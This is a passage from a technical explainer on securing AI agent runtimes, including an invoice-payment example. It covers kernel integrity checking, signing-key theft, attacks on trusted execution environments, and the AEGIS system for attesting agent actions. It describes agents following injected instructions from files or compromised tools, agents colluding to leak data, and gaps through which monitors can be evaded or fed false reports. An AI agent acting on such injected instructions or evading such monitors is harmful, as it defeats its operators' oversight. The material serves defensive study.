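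ReDAS checks some memory allocation rules at other times, but the checks at kernel requests matter most for protecting the evidence, because an attacker has to make such a request to attack the kernel from the program. If the earlier stages of the attack broke a rule, ReDAS will have extended the register before the attacker takes over the kernel. The attacker can then delete the record, but the verifier will find that the record and the register no longer match.

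Kil tested ReDAS on nine programs with known security faults, including web servers and a download tool. ReDAS recorded a violation in all ten attacks and raised no false alarms during normal use. Kil could measure the speed of five programs, which ran 8 percent slower on average with ReDAS.

The absence of false alarms depends on how well the training covered normal use. For one web server, Kil wrote 70 scenarios and expanded them into 13,000 training sessions. For two other programs, the tests of normal use mostly repeated the training, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Evidence for the data rules is also limited, because none of the public attacks available to Kil violated one and Kil had to adapt an existing attack that would.

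ReDAS can miss an attack that changes memory its rules don't cover, or one whose effects disappear before the next check. It also assumes that the kernel was sound at boot and that the attacker has no physical access.

Another weakness is that a healthy program leaves the register at its initial value. If an attacker took over the kernel through a program that ReDAS wasn't monitoring and then stopped ReDAS, the register would still hold that value, and the verifier would conclude that no rule had failed. Measured boot can show that ReDAS was present at the start, but not that it is still working.

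Applying ReDAS to agent runtimes would take further work. For a runtime written in Python, the structural rules would describe the Python interpreter instead of the runtime's own code. The rule about the cap would also need an update whenever the firm signed a new limit. An agent that follows a malicious instruction in an invoice may break none of these rules, because its runtime is working as designed.

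Restarting from a clean image removes an altered runtime from memory even if nobody has detected it. If the firm restarts the invoice agent every 24 hours, an attacker who gets in at a random time keeps access for 12 hours on average. But the attacker can return the same way if the fault that let them in hasn't been fixed. A restart that restores the agent's old working files may also restore whatever the attacker left in them.

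Something outside the runtime has to carry out the restart, since an altered runtime could report a restart that never happened. If the whole machine reboots, the TPM can provide evidence of the reboot, because its signed reports include a counter that rises at each reset.

Short-lived credentials limit what an attacker can do with a stolen copy. If the ledger credential lasts ten minutes, an attacker who copies it to another machine can use it for at most ten minutes. But the altered runtime can keep requesting new credentials, and its start-up measurements still match. The short lifetime helps against that runtime only after somebody detects the problem and tells the ledger company to stop renewing the credential.

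### Stolen keys and harmful policies

Suppose a thief steals the firm's signing key and publishes version 1.5.0 of the invoice bundle, with a cap of 500 dollars and a valid signature. A machine whose lockfile pins version 1.4.0 rejects the new bundle until someone runs a routine update. The update could then fetch version 1.5.0, accept its signature and write the new bundle's hash into the lockfile. The lockfile therefore protects the machine between updates, but not during one unless a person reviews the change.

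The firm could detect the theft by watching the transparency log for versions it didn't publish. A remote verifier with its own list of approved bundles would also reject version 1.5.0, as long as the thief couldn't add to that list. A verifier that checks only for the firm's signature would accept it.

If a firm replaces its signing key frequently, a thief has less time to use a stolen one. But even if each key works for only an hour, the loader could accept a bundle signed within that hour for up to 365 days under Microsoft's proposed default. The firm would have to revoke the bundle as well as the key.

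Requiring signatures from two people makes a single stolen key useless. Suppose three people hold keys and any two must sign. If each key has a 2 percent chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is:

```
3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012
```

That is about 0.12 percent, compared with 2 percent for a system with one key. The firm can also keep working if one person loses a key. The calculation is wrong if all three people keep their keys on the same build server, because one break-in would expose them all.

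If `trust.yaml` contains the two-signature rule, an attacker who can rewrite the file can remove the rule. The firm therefore has to protect the file at least as well as it protects the bundles, perhaps by requiring two signatures on it too and giving the verifier its expected hash.

Requiring two signatures can also stop a harmful policy that an authorized person signs by mistake or on purpose. If one administrator raises the cap to 500 dollars, the second can refuse to sign. This works only if the second understands the change. A signing tool that displays "spending cap: 50 to 500" makes that more likely than one that displays a hash. Each person should also use a separate machine, since a compromised tool could display one policy and sign another.

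If both people approve the policy, the remaining protection is a limit that neither of them controls, such as the ledger company's own cap.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

A verifier trusts a TEE report because only genuine hardware should be able to sign it. Researchers have recently found several ways around this protection. Manufacturers' responses have depended largely on whether they had promised to defend against the type of attacker involved.

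*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that became public in October 2025, weeks after two others (The Hacker News, 2025). Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had a fully trusted, up-to-date status. They could then sign reports for software that ran without any TEE protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors while running work unprotected, and extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP.

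The attacker needs physical access to the computer and, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system kernel. The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had estimated about $170,000 for a similar set-up.

SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither planned to issue mitigations. Both companies consider such physical attacks out of scope. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the part of its current processors that the attack relies on.

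With an extracted key, an attacker could run the invoice agent with a 500-dollar cap and sign a report that shows the approved configuration. If the firm keeps the machine in its own office, it has the physical access the attack requires. The ledger company would then have to trust the firm, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary. If the machine is in a large cloud provider's data centre, the ledger company can instead trust the provider to keep the firm and everyone else away from the hardware.

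Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some TEE operators have begun to adopt. One verifies that the hardware is in a secure cloud location, and the other accepts reports only from specific processors in places known to be secure. A list of processors would exclude a key taken from a machine an attacker bought second-hand, but not one taken by an employee with access to a listed machine.

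Attackers don't always need physical access to forge attestation reports. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that forges SEV-SNP reports and can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, as a malicious cloud provider might. Tom's Hardware reported a success rate of 100 percent. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack on SEV-SNP by a malicious hypervisor.

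SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against this type of attacker, and AMD acknowledged the Fabricked vulnerability after the researchers reported it in August 2025. By contrast, AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says that the company plans no mitigation for a physical attack because it is outside the published threat model. AMD has made at least one exception, releasing mitigations as an extra layer of defence against the attack in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which also requires physical access.

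A fix helps the ledger company only if the company can tell which machines have installed it. After Google researchers reported a vulnerability involving malicious microcode, AMD released an update, and a confidential virtual machine can use its attestation report to confirm that the update is installed. A verifier can then refuse reports from machines without it. Checking for updates doesn't protect against the TEE.fail attack, which succeeded on fully updated Intel machines.

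A genuine report can also come from the wrong machine. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* discusses research from TU Dresden that found relay vulnerabilities in several protocols for linking an attestation to an encrypted connection. The ledger company could receive a valid report from an approved machine while exchanging data with a different one. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software and says its own design avoids the problem, so its account isn't independent.

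### AEGIS: attesting what the agent does

An agent can cause harm even when its hardware, runtime and policy are all approved. AEGIS, a system from Texas Tech University and NVIDIA, therefore attests the agent's actions. Li, Niu and colleagues (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026) designed it for shared supercomputers, where an agent usually has all the permissions of the person who started it. They are mainly concerned that an authorized agent will start following an attacker's instructions, perhaps after reading them in a data file.

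Before the agent starts, AEGIS gives it a signed profile of permitted behaviour and ties the profile to the agent's job number. The profile can list files, network addresses and tools. It can also limit running time and how much data the agent sends, and restrict sharing with other agents. A person can write the profile, adapt a template or have a language model infer it from the task.

On each computer, a collector records system calls that open, read or write files, make connections, send data or start programs. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. Every second, the collector sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the profile.

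The response depends on how serious the violation is. AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files or suspend its job. For the most serious violations, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials. It does this through Slurm, the cluster's job scheduler.

The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, AEGIS can raise an alert even if each action looks normal by itself.

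Li and colleagues tested four types of attack three times each on one 256-core machine. In three types, the malicious content came from a shared file system, another user's job on the same machine, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, several agents worked together to leak data. AEGIS detected all of them, typically after half a second.

That delay reflects the one-second interval, because the attacks started about halfway through it. In the median run, between 50 and 519 bytes had left the machine before detection, depending on the attack. This is little data, but 50 bytes can hold a password. Slurm then needs more time to stop the agent.

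In a separate simulation, Li and colleagues compared AEGIS with simpler defences on the same four attacks:

| Defence | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| AEGIS | 4 of 4 |
| Monitoring network traffic for leaked data | 2 of 4 |
| Auditing file access | 2 of 4 |
| A strict sandbox | 2 of 4 |
| Analysing each agent's behaviour separately | 0 of 4 |

Four attacks are too few to establish a general detection rate, especially since the same team designed the attacks and the defence. The result also depends on an optional component, off by default, that looks for known malicious text. Without it, AEGIS missed the compromised tool in the simulation. With a profile that restricted only file paths, AEGIS detected none of the attacks.

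AEGIS raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows containing 42 actions. If those actions were independent and typical, the result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 percent. Even at a much lower rate, an agent that performs a thousand actions a day could trigger many false alarms.

The central verifier used about 0.04 percent of the processor's time at the one-second setting. The collector's overhead depends more on what the agent is doing. In a deliberately demanding test, reading files took 28 percent longer and making network connections took 4 percent longer. In simulations with a mixed workload, the overall slowdown rose from 1.1 percent with 10 agents to 4 percent with 500.

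For the invoice agent, AEGIS could detect a connection to a third host, but probably not a 500-dollar payment to the approved ledger. The system calls show the destination and the amount of data, but encryption hides the payment. The component that enforces the spending cap has to read the request before encryption or after the ledger company decrypts it.

AEGIS also can't stop the first harmful action, because it responds only after the collector has recorded a violation. Li and colleagues suggest stronger controls at the point of action for resources where this delay is unacceptable. They also recommend that people review the profiles in high-risk settings, since AEGIS won't report an action that a profile wrongly permits.

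The collector has to record every relevant action, link it to the right job and report it accurately and on time. Random challenges from the verifier make late reports easier to notice. But the collector gets its information from the kernel, so AEGIS has to trust both, along with the scheduler and the verifier's signing keys. A TPM report could show that the machine started with an approved kernel and collector, but if an attacker altered either afterwards, the collector could keep sending signed reports of normal behaviour while the agent did something else.
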